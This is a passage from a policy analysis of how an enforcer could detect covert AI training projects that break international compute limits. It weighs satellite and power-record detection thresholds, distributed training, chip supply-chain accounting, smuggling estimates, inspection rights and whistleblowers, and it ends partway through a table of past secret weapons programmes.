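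At 1,000 H100e, a site no longer has cooling towers. Suppliers' standard designs for a 1 MW data center use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices also have. At 100 H100e, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container with the same kind of air conditioning as 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

| Site | Power | Visible from above | Others with a similar steady power demand | Known data centers of at least this power, 2023 |
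|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Very large buildings, substations, transmission lines | Aluminium smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | 110–225 |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | Chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges | 1,325–30,000 |
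| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual | Millions of American businesses | 10,000–30,000 |

Power records weaken as evidence in the same way. A data center draws nearly the same power at night as during the day, unlike most commercial buildings. A steady 10 MW is obvious to an electricity company, but it could also come from a factory or from one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified. Power records are still useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks normal may have an abnormal electricity bill. Unlike satellite images, though, the bill is available to an enforcer only with the electricity company's help, and closer pictures from aircraft require permission to enter the rival's airspace.

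Two other methods add little to a search. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but cannot search a whole country. Intercepting network traffic reveals little because a training run's distinctive traffic stays inside the data center.

The counts in the last column come from *Compute at Scale* by Pilz and Heim (2023), who added up the large data centers that big technology companies report and checked the total against the industry's electricity use. The ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals, so Pilz and Heim saw a substantial chance that the true number lay outside them. Koopmanschap and Barten derived the 1 MW figure from the counts above and below it, rather than estimating it independently. If a fifth of all these data centers are in China, as Pilz and Heim thought likely, an enforcer worried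 about China would have had about 70 to 270 known sites to check above 10 MW, and 2,000 to 6,000 above 0.1 MW.

These numbers are now too low. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025 for the biggest cloud and internet companies alone, which is more than the top of the 2023 range for the whole world. Pilz and Heim also expected to have missed many data centers in China. The list of sites to check would have to include other kinds of buildings too, because a hidden data center would presumably look like something else. Any hospital or cold store that resembles a data center could cause a false alarm.

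Researchers using public sources have found only a small part of the world's AI hardware so far. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI's directory of the largest data centers covers 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. According to Epoch AI, an older database covered 10 to 20 percent of the computing power in AI clusters in early 2025, but only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The public evidence is therefore thinnest for China, the country that most of this debate is about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as expecting some sites to be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and warning that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. These results are not a fair test of what an intelligence agency could do, since Epoch AI uses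 only public sources and looks mainly for large sites.

### The test behind the 10 MW figure

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests on one experiment, which tested a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The classifier is a program that tries to tell data centers from other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One was a small university cluster.

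Four misses are weak evidence that sites below 10 MW can't be detected. A method that could detect half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no misses between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the exact detection limit is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They say it proves that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The engineering argument about cooling towers, which doesn't depend on the classifier, supports a limit between 1 and 10 MW.

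Scher and colleagues reach a similar judgment, though they did not test it. They consider sites of 100,000 chips easy to find and sites of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

These judgments are all about data centers that nobody tried to hide. Concealment weakens the signals at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. They still think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide, and say their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain. A detection probability close to 100 percent at 10,000 H100e is therefore much too high for the enforcer to assume against a government that is trying to avoid detection.

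The computing capacity of a site at the edge of detection also grows as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to hold 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028 while using 395 MW, which would raise its capacity from about 840 to about 2,300 H100e per megawatt. A 10 MW building with the same mix of chips would hold about 23,000 H100e, so a site at the edge of detection would have more than twice the capacity that Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A rival that cannot buy the newest chips would gain less.

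### What each limit allows

Suppose that satellites detect every site of at least 10,000 H100e and no smaller ones. In a year, a site just under that size could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is roughly the lowest limit that satellites alone could enforce, and it would allow training runs with about 40 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's. If concealment raises the smallest detectable site to 100,000 H100e, the lowest enforceable limit rises to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above every ban threshold in the table.

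With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the enforcer has to find sites of at least about 80,000 H100e, and only a few hundred known data centers in the world are that large. That search is feasible, although a well-concealed site might escape it. At 10^25 FLOP, the minimum falls to about 800 H100e, and satellites probably cannot distinguish a site that size from a hospital. At 10^24 FLOP, it falls to about 80 H100e, and satellite images and power records are almost useless. The objection that projects could be hidden is therefore much stronger against MIRI's limit than against Aguirre's.

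A higher limit also permits more dangerous work, so choosing it does not by itself answer the objection. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do serious harm, an enforcer with a limit of 10^27 might find every illegal site and still fail to prevent that harm. The enforcer would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit. Each reduction would make the smallest relevant site harder to find.

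Scher and colleagues rely on much more than satellites to defend their low limit. Under their plan, authorities would register all clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would spend up to two years on the rest. They would find the smaller clusters mainly through sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring. Much of this work would fall to each country's own police and regulators, who would be poorly placed to find a project that their own government was hiding. Because a state could deliberately undermine its own search, Scher and colleagues add foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies. An enforcer acting without the rival's consent would have the intelligence agencies but not the inspectors or the police.

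### Training spread over many sites

So far, each project has occupied a single site. Companies usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods train a separate copy of the model at each site and combine the copies only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections are enough.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo. Researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than standard distributed training, and the model did as well on common benchmarks as one trained in a single data center. When a site failed, the run lost only that site's most recent work and continued.

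This model was small by current standards. Its 12 billion parameters take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, while Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, so the 2026 test is better evidence of quality and reliability than of growth in size. The same paper warns that if the methods keep scaling, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect large training runs within a decade, but nobody has publicly shown that a run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would work with these methods.

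If splitting a run across sites did work, the threshold would no longer determine the size of the site. Ten sites of 1,000 H100e could together reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, as fast as one site of 10,000, if splitting the work didn't reduce efficiency. The enforcer would then have to find buildings that use 1 MW instead of 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of sites with 5,000 chips that jointly carry out a large run, and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

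Splitting a project also gives the enforcer more sites to find. If the enforcer has a 90 percent chance of finding a single site of 10,000 H100e, splitting it into a hundred sites of 100 H100e makes the whole project more likely to stay hidden only if the chance of finding each small site is below about 2.3 percent. Satellites alone might well have a lower chance than that of finding such a small site, but the sites must also communicate, which a single hidden site can largely avoid.

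Distributed training also weakens the premise that a rival needs to hide only one site. One undetected site is enough only if it is large enough to finish the project by itself. If ten sites could finish a training run in 29 days and the enforcer shuts down nine of them, the remaining site would need 9.5 months. If only one of a hundred sites remained, a 29-day run would take eight years. The rival therefore has to keep a large share of its sites hidden, and an enforcer that finds half of them early in the run roughly doubles the time the rest of the work takes.

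To make distributed training harder, Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, or having internet providers monitor for suspicious patterns of data transfer. A memory cap works because each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model, so small sites can train only small models. MIRI's draft already includes a cap of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100 chips. Lowering the size limit would make the search more intrusive, and Barnett warns that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' monitoring.

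Limits on connection speed look less promising. The draft treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, but the links in the 2026 test were much slower. The draft's definition also covers any chips that work together over a network, whatever the connection speed, so such a project would still be illegal but harder for inspectors to recognize. Al Ramiah and colleagues also doubt that bandwidth limits will remain useful for long.

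Splitting a project over small clusters least affects the detection methods that do not depend on the size of a building. Baker and colleagues expect two of these, whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip, to keep working. A run that needs 10,000 chips in one building still needs at least 10,000 when the developer spreads it over a hundred buildings, so at least as many chips would be missing from the enforcer's records.

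## Counting chips instead of searching for sites

An enforcer that searches for secret buildings never knows how many it has still to find. An enforcer that counts chips starts from a total. Chip accounting compares the chips that factories have made with the chips whose location the enforcer knows, and the difference limits what a rival can have hidden:

largest possible hidden stock = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed or worn out

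Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips, and inspectors have counted 930,000 in declared data centers and watched another 40,000 being destroyed. At most 30,000 chips can then be in secret sites. This rules out a hidden site of 50,000 chips, which no number of satellite searches that find nothing could do. It doesn't show that a secret site exists, because the missing chips might be in a forgotten warehouse, or the records might be wrong.

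The limit fails if any of the three numbers is wrong in the rival's favour. If a factory made 20,000 chips without reporting them, the rival could have 50,000 after all. Dummy chips in a declared data center or a false record of destruction would have the same effect.

Scher and Thiergart prefer counting chips to searching for data centers because they think a government could probably hide a site of 5,000 chips, provided it had the chips. Such a site needs about 6 MW, and the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more. Counting chips also spares inspectors many visits to data centers that don't run AI. When they wrote in 2024, AI used less than a fifth of all data center electricity, and some of the other sites ran classified government networks that no state would want to open to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction.

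### Where inspectors can count

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can use it. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor and sends the design to a factory, which makes many copies on a disc of silicon and cuts them apart into dies. A memory company provides high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a finished chip, and a server maker installs the chip in a server.

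| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Orders to factories, sales to customers |
| Fabrication | TSMC, and SMIC in China | Working and defective dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks and their buyers |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | Serial numbers and delivery addresses |

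Inspectors can check counts from different stages of production against one another. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, and a packaging plant receives 600,000 stacks but reports only 90,000 finished chips. Those chips used 540,000 stacks, so the plant has to explain what happened to the other 60,000, which are enough for 10,000 chips. A rival would need matching false records at several companies to hide the chips. Inspectors would also have to watch the scrap, since a plant could label good dies as defective.

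Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories would need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten add that no other company matches TSMC's scale or quality in the advanced packaging that the best AI chips need. They think an enforcer could control new production by tracking every chip from the factory to a monitored data center, refusing transfers to anywhere else, and closing any factory it could not track. They also think nobody can currently build a secret factory for such chips, because the plants are too large and complex. If that changed, the factory would still be easier to find than the data centers that used its chips. With new production under control, the enforcer would have to search only for chips made before the regime began.

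China's own production is the weak point in this plan. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output in 2026 is only about 4 percent of Nvidia's. But an enforcer without inspectors in Chinese factories has to estimate that output, and any error makes the balance wrong by the same amount. If Nvidia made 10 million H100e in a year, Huawei would make 400,000, and an enforcer that underestimated this by a quarter would miss 100,000.

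Chinese chips also make up a much larger share of China's stock than of the world's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this compute comes from Chinese manufacturers and from data centers abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet. Chips rented abroad can't be used at a hidden site in China, so Chinese-made chips are a larger share of the compute that could be hidden there than of the total.

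### Knowing the owner but not the place

Outside researchers at Epoch AI have already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

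They describe these figures as numbers of chips, but ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e, so the unit is probably H100e. A chip count can be much larger than its H100e equivalent. In 2025, *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, warned that Nvidia was about to send China more than 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip designed to comply with export controls. At the conversion rate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, these would equal only about 200,000 H100e. (H100e measures arithmetic speed, so it understates the H20's value for running finished models, the job that suits it best.) *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, estimates that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Reading that figure as H100e would put China's computing capacity more than 60 percent above ChinaTalk's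 estimate.

Identifying a chip's owner also falls well short of locating the chip. Epoch AI (2026) infers who owns Nvidia's chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers collectively, because it has seen no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The evidence is best for the largest buyers, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. This is reassuring to a government that wants to verify American compliance, but it is little help in locating China's chips.

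Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to establish a chip's location. Inspectors can visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Or the chip can answer signed messages from servers around the world, which time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The second method requires no visit, but a government that extracted the chip's secret signing key could send the replies from somewhere else.

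Epoch AI's smuggling study describes a case in which counting chips exposed a gap. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's records of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. But the count gives investigators a specific company to question, which an unusual cooling unit on a satellite image would not.

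### What smugglers have managed

American export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has no general system for tracking chips after their sale. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock.

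The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, left legal supply chains. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials have noticed between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends mostly on this assumption. Without discounting for false allegations, 282,000 H100e implies a total of about 350,000 at the highest detection rate and 2.8 million at the lowest. Adjusting for doubts about each case brings the method's median estimate to 530,000.

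The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000. The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because some cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI compares its total with an earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100e. The two totals are only 23 percent apart when counted as chips, at 466,000 and 378,000. The gap widens to 47 percent in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips included more of the newest and fastest models.

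Trade records alone reveal little of this smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, while a single indictment of Supermicro employees alleges diversions worth $2.5 billion. Occasional inspections do not rule out diversion either. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

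However, a smuggled chip is not necessarily part of a secret project. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so buyers have little reason to hide them from their own government, which could declare them under an agreement. Many of the chips are also scattered. Dealers told the *New York Times* of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a covert project would have to combine thousands of such lots. Larger operations are possible, since the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, but investigators noticed both.

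Smuggled chips would still be convenient for a government that wanted to cheat. Epoch AI describes the 282,000 H100e of allegedly smuggled chips as about a quarter of the compute that China obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch's ownership data show almost exactly that amount for China, so the smuggled chips are probably attributed to other owners in those data.

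### What an agreement might miss

The enforcer should lose track of fewer chips when inspectors are at work. MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would be unmonitored, which is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the 20 million that exist today. The AI Futures Project's median is 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million H100e in its scenario at the start of 2029. As a share of the world's compute, that is within MIRI's range.

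Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the same scenario, credits the AI Futures Project with an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The 1.5 percent they would miss is slightly above the project's published range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent, so it is better read as a bad outcome than as the expected one. Out of a stock of 200 million H100e, it would be 3 million, twice the project's median.

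The post then applies the same percentage to China and concludes that the United States could monitor at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. This doesn't follow, because the published range is a share of the world's compute, not of China's. If China had an eighth of the world's compute, as ChinaTalk estimates for today, hiding 1.5 percent of the world's total would mean hiding 12 percent of its own, and the United States would be monitoring 88 percent of China's chips.

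| Source | What it estimates | Method | Amount | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Compute with no known owner | Epoch AI's ownership data and a judgment about further tracing | About 1 million (probably H100e) | 5% |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled to China through 2025 | Alleged cases, numbers of dealers and their sales | 290,000–1.6 million H100e, median 660,000 | 3% at the median |
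| MIRI | Compute left unmonitored under an agreement | One researcher's guess | 10,000–500,000 H100e | 0.05–2.5% of today's stock |
| AI Futures Project | Compute China could divert before a deal without unambiguous evidence | Model with an 80 percent interval | Median near 1.5 million H100e | 0.1–1.4% of a future stock |

The two upper rows describe a world without inspections, and the two lower rows describe plans that no government has tried. So the improvement from about 3 percent to about 1 percent is a forecast by people who favour such agreements. The forecast is plausible because smugglers have so far faced little tracking, but a government diverting chips would have more money and better cover than the smugglers did.

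### The same percentage of a growing stock

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that a fixed percentage error soon hides far more compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total at 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in January, and later figures put it above 20 million. An error of 1 percent hides 200,000 H100e in a stock of 20 million, and 2 million in a stock of 200 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, so the smaller amount is about half of OpenAI's 2024 capacity and the larger is more than all of its 2025 capacity. To keep the hidden amount at 200,000, the enforcer would have to account for 99.9 percent of the larger stock.

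Whether the percentage error or the absolute error matters more depends on the danger. If the enforcer fears that a covert project will overtake the legal ones, the percentage is the better guide, because the legal projects are growing too. The absolute error matters more if a certain amount of compute is dangerous in itself, which is the assumption behind every proposed compute threshold. The same absolute error also becomes more serious each year as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency triples annually, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

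If the limit is on the absolute number of hidden chips, a rough count now can be better than a careful count later. Suppose the enforcer starts today and misses 5 percent of 20 million H100e, or 1 million. If it then tracks every new chip, the hidden stock will still be at most 1 million when the world has 200 million. An enforcer that waits until then and misses only 1 percent will leave 2 million hidden. The early count loses this advantage if the enforcer fails to track about 0.6 percent of the 180 million H100e that factories add in the meantime, because that would double the hidden stock.

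Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty with plutonium. They compare the amount a plant should contain, according to its records, with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 percent amounts to 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so that error could hide enough plutonium for about ten.

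Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium. Plutonium in a processing plant is often in liquids and powders, and some of it sticks to the pipes, so the accounts rarely balance exactly even when nobody is cheating. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and an honest owner could in principle produce every one. Once the records are good, missing chips are therefore stronger evidence of cheating than a small amount of missing plutonium. The harder part is getting good records for chips that companies sold years before anyone planned to count them.

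### Chips hidden before the count, and chips that wear out

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for controlling chips. It argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because they are rare, expensive and soon replaced by better ones. But according to IFP, Huawei stockpiled components for such chips, including chip dies and high-bandwidth memory, before American controls took effect. A list of finished chips would leave out these components, so the count has to include them too.

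Negotiations would give a rival time to prepare, so the AI Futures Project assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal. Scher and colleagues want governments to collect intelligence on each other's chips before an agreement begins, and to send staff to the major data centers on the day it takes effect so that nobody can move chips out. Sales records from chip and server makers would cover the previous few years. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programs bought most of their chips through channels that left some record.

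Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census from the same kinds of records, with a low threshold for registration because a registry costs little to run. If a type of chip later proves more dangerous than expected, the authorities will already know who has it. They think a census could reduce the unaccounted compute until it is no more worrying than other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Most definitions of an AI chip exclude gaming chips, so the balance doesn't count them. Scher and Thiergart worry that a rival could connect large numbers of gaming chips, but expect informers or intelligence agencies to notice.

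Old chips are the hardest to trace but also the least powerful. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership are weaker for the years before 2023, when the A100 was Nvidia's leading data center chip. The 400 A100s in one smuggling case had only as much computing power as 126 H100s.

A hidden stock also shrinks as its chips fail, but nobody has a good estimate of how fast. If 10 percent failed each year, 500,000 H100e would fall to about 295,000 in five years. At 5 percent, about 387,000 would remain. A rival could slow the decline by keeping chips in storage or using broken ones for parts, so the enforcer should be careful about subtracting assumed failures.

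An owner of declared chips could cheat by reporting a working chip as broken and moving it to a secret site. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, which would also stop anyone from repairing them. They also suggest that intelligence agencies watch the repair trade as part of monitoring the black market.

### Counting without the rival's consent

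An American-led enforcer could do much of the counting without China's agreement, because most of the important factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It could then estimate how many chips had entered China, but it would not know where they were. On Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.1 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, plus perhaps 660,000 from smugglers. Without inspectors to locate these chips, China could be hiding up to 1.8 million H100e, or about 9 percent of the world's compute. This is far above the AI Futures Project's range for an agreed regime.

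That figure is an upper limit. A real covert project would probably be much smaller, because China would have to take the chips from companies that use them, and satellites might show large data centers going idle. To lower the limit, the enforcer has to let fewer chips into China, which depends on export controls and on allies that own the factories. A long lead in AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for having these. Export controls on finished chips also don't stop China from making its own, and every year of uninspected production adds to the amount it could hide.

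## What inspection rights add, and what past secret weapons programmes show

An enforcer that counts chips from outside may learn how many a rival could be hiding, but to find them it usually needs people or instruments on the rival's territory. What they can find depends on where they may go. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes arrangements that range from no access at all to foreign monitors living beside a missile factory. (Mauricio Baker also led the later study of six verification layers.)

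### What each level of access can establish

The first American and Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on national technical means alone, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as an opening for spies. Satellites could count missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, but satellites worked better with the other side's help. Later treaties banned the jamming of satellites and the hiding of mobile missiles under nets, and sometimes required a state to open roofs so that satellites could see its weapons.

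An enforcer acting without consent gets none of this help and would learn little about how a rival uses its computers. The Oxford researchers Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods used without a state's consent reveal its activities in broad outline, such as its investment in chips and power, but no reliable detail about its computations.

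Visits to declared sites add that detail. A state lists its sites and what each one holds, and inspectors check the list by counting, weighing and measuring. Cameras and seals record changes between visits. A detailed list also makes lying riskier. If a state reports only its total number of missiles, inspectors have to see most of its bases to prove the total false, but if it reports a number for each base, one visit can be enough.

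These checks began in the early 1970s for countries without nuclear weapons, and according to Baker, no state has since tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full safeguards. Iraq did plan to, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to build one or two bombs from reactor fuel that inspectors were already monitoring, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

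A challenge inspection can settle a suspicion about an undeclared site, even for governments that may not trust a satellite image or a document from a foreign intelligence agency. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for uranium particles, which may remain after the equipment has been removed. Chips leave no such residue, so if a rival cleared a building in time, inspectors would find only an oversized power supply and cooling system.

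The right to inspect is useful even when the other side refuses an inspection. Suppose an honest state would refuse 10 percent of the time, to protect unrelated military secrets, and a cheating state would refuse 80 percent of the time. An enforcer that initially saw a 20 percent chance of cheating should raise its estimate to 67 percent after a refusal. Without an agreed right to inspect, honest states would refuse almost as often as cheating ones, so the enforcer would learn very little from a refusal.

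Some treaties have allowed monitors to stay. The United States and the Soviet Union sent teams of 30 people to live near missile assembly plants, where they checked every object leaving the site that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The two countries dropped this monitoring from their 2010 treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Such monitoring would work less well at a chip factory, since a worker could carry a chip out in a bag.

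MIRI proposes resident auditors inside AI companies instead, and points out that every American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. Auditors could see whether a company was keeping a promise to stop research. They would not see a second team in another city, though they might notice that some of the best researchers had left.

| Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
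|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Large buildings and power supplies | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Visits to declared sites | Whether the declared chips are there | Everything at undeclared sites |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected building holds a project | Buildings nobody suspects, and equipment moved in time |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The existence, purpose and place of a hidden project | Projects with a small and loyal staff |
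| Resident auditors | What the staff of a known organization work on | People working elsewhere |
| Monitoring of chips | What known chips have computed | Chips outside the system |

### Which of the six layers reach a hidden site

Baker and colleagues designed each of their six layers to verify a state's entire use of AI chips. An enforcer looking for a covert project mainly needs to check that no large undeclared stock of chips exists, which is one part of that task.

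The three hardware layers work best on chips that inspectors already know about. A chip could sign a record of how it produced each model, devices on the network cables could compare the traffic with what the owner reported, and power meters could reveal that a data center used more electricity than its declared work required.

Baker and colleagues suggest building a lock into chips in case inspectors lose track of them. The lock would slow a chip down unless it regularly received a new digital licence, which the enforcer would issue only to owners who followed the rules. A hidden cluster of these chips would soon become useless even if nobody found it. This would almost completely answer the objection that projects could be hidden, but only for chips that had such a lock.

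The lock would have to withstand a government with its own engineers and physical possession of the chips. Current security features would probably fail. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Chips with a flawed lock might need replacing, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A rival that makes its own chips would also have to agree to include the lock.

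Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They based this on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. Their main scheme combines special monitoring hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. Until such a system exists, an enforcer would have to rely mostly on people.

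Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of them would report it. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, that would fall to 25 percent.

Whistleblower programmes are meant to raise the chance that any one person who knows of a secret project will report it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read part of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognize a lie. Regular in-person meetings with foreign inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and anonymity and rewards would make them more willing to speak. Interviews may also catch people who don't want to report anything, if their stories conflict.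 All these measures need the host government's cooperation, whereas an intelligence agency can look for informers without it.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme suggests that the chance of any one person exposing a secret project can be tiny under a dictatorship. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. If each had even a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it, there would have been a 93 percent chance that somebody did. Yet no informer is known to have revealed its main method of enriching uranium before the Gulf War. Many of the workers probably didn't know what they were building, and neither would electricians at a hidden data centre.

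Inspectors could instead keep track of the people able to run a covert project. MIRI guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on it. Checking on 500 people would be far easier than checking every large building in a country. But tracking people becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, and a government could also train new experts unknown abroad.

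### Random visits and directed visits

Baker and colleagues consider inspections for undeclared clusters only a supplement to the six layers, because inspectors first need a reason to suspect a particular place. If a rival has 30,000 buildings that could hold a covert project, and inspectors visit 300 of them a year at random, they have a 1 percent chance each year of visiting the right one.

Suppose intelligence first narrows the list to 1,000 buildings. If the site is among them, the same 300 visits have a 30 percent chance of finding it. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the site is on the shorter list, the chance of finding it falls to 15 percent. Using the shorter list is still better than choosing at random from the full list as long as it has more than a 3.3 percent chance of containing the site, so even poor intelligence helps a lot.

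Real inspection quotas have been much smaller than 300. According to Baker, treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and only at declared sites. With 28 visits, an enforcer would need to narrow its list to 56 buildings to have an even chance of visiting a secret site on it. A good informer would help such an enforcer more than the right to make more visits.

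The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depends on tips to find undeclared sites. Baker concludes that voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, since the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret facilities. The enforcer therefore still has to search by national technical means, even when an agency visits suspected sites.

### What exposed past programmes

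Several governments have run large secret weapons programmes while bound by treaties that forbade them. The dates below mark when the main secret work or construction began, and some are approximate.

| Programme | Started | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, expanded after the 1972 ban | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
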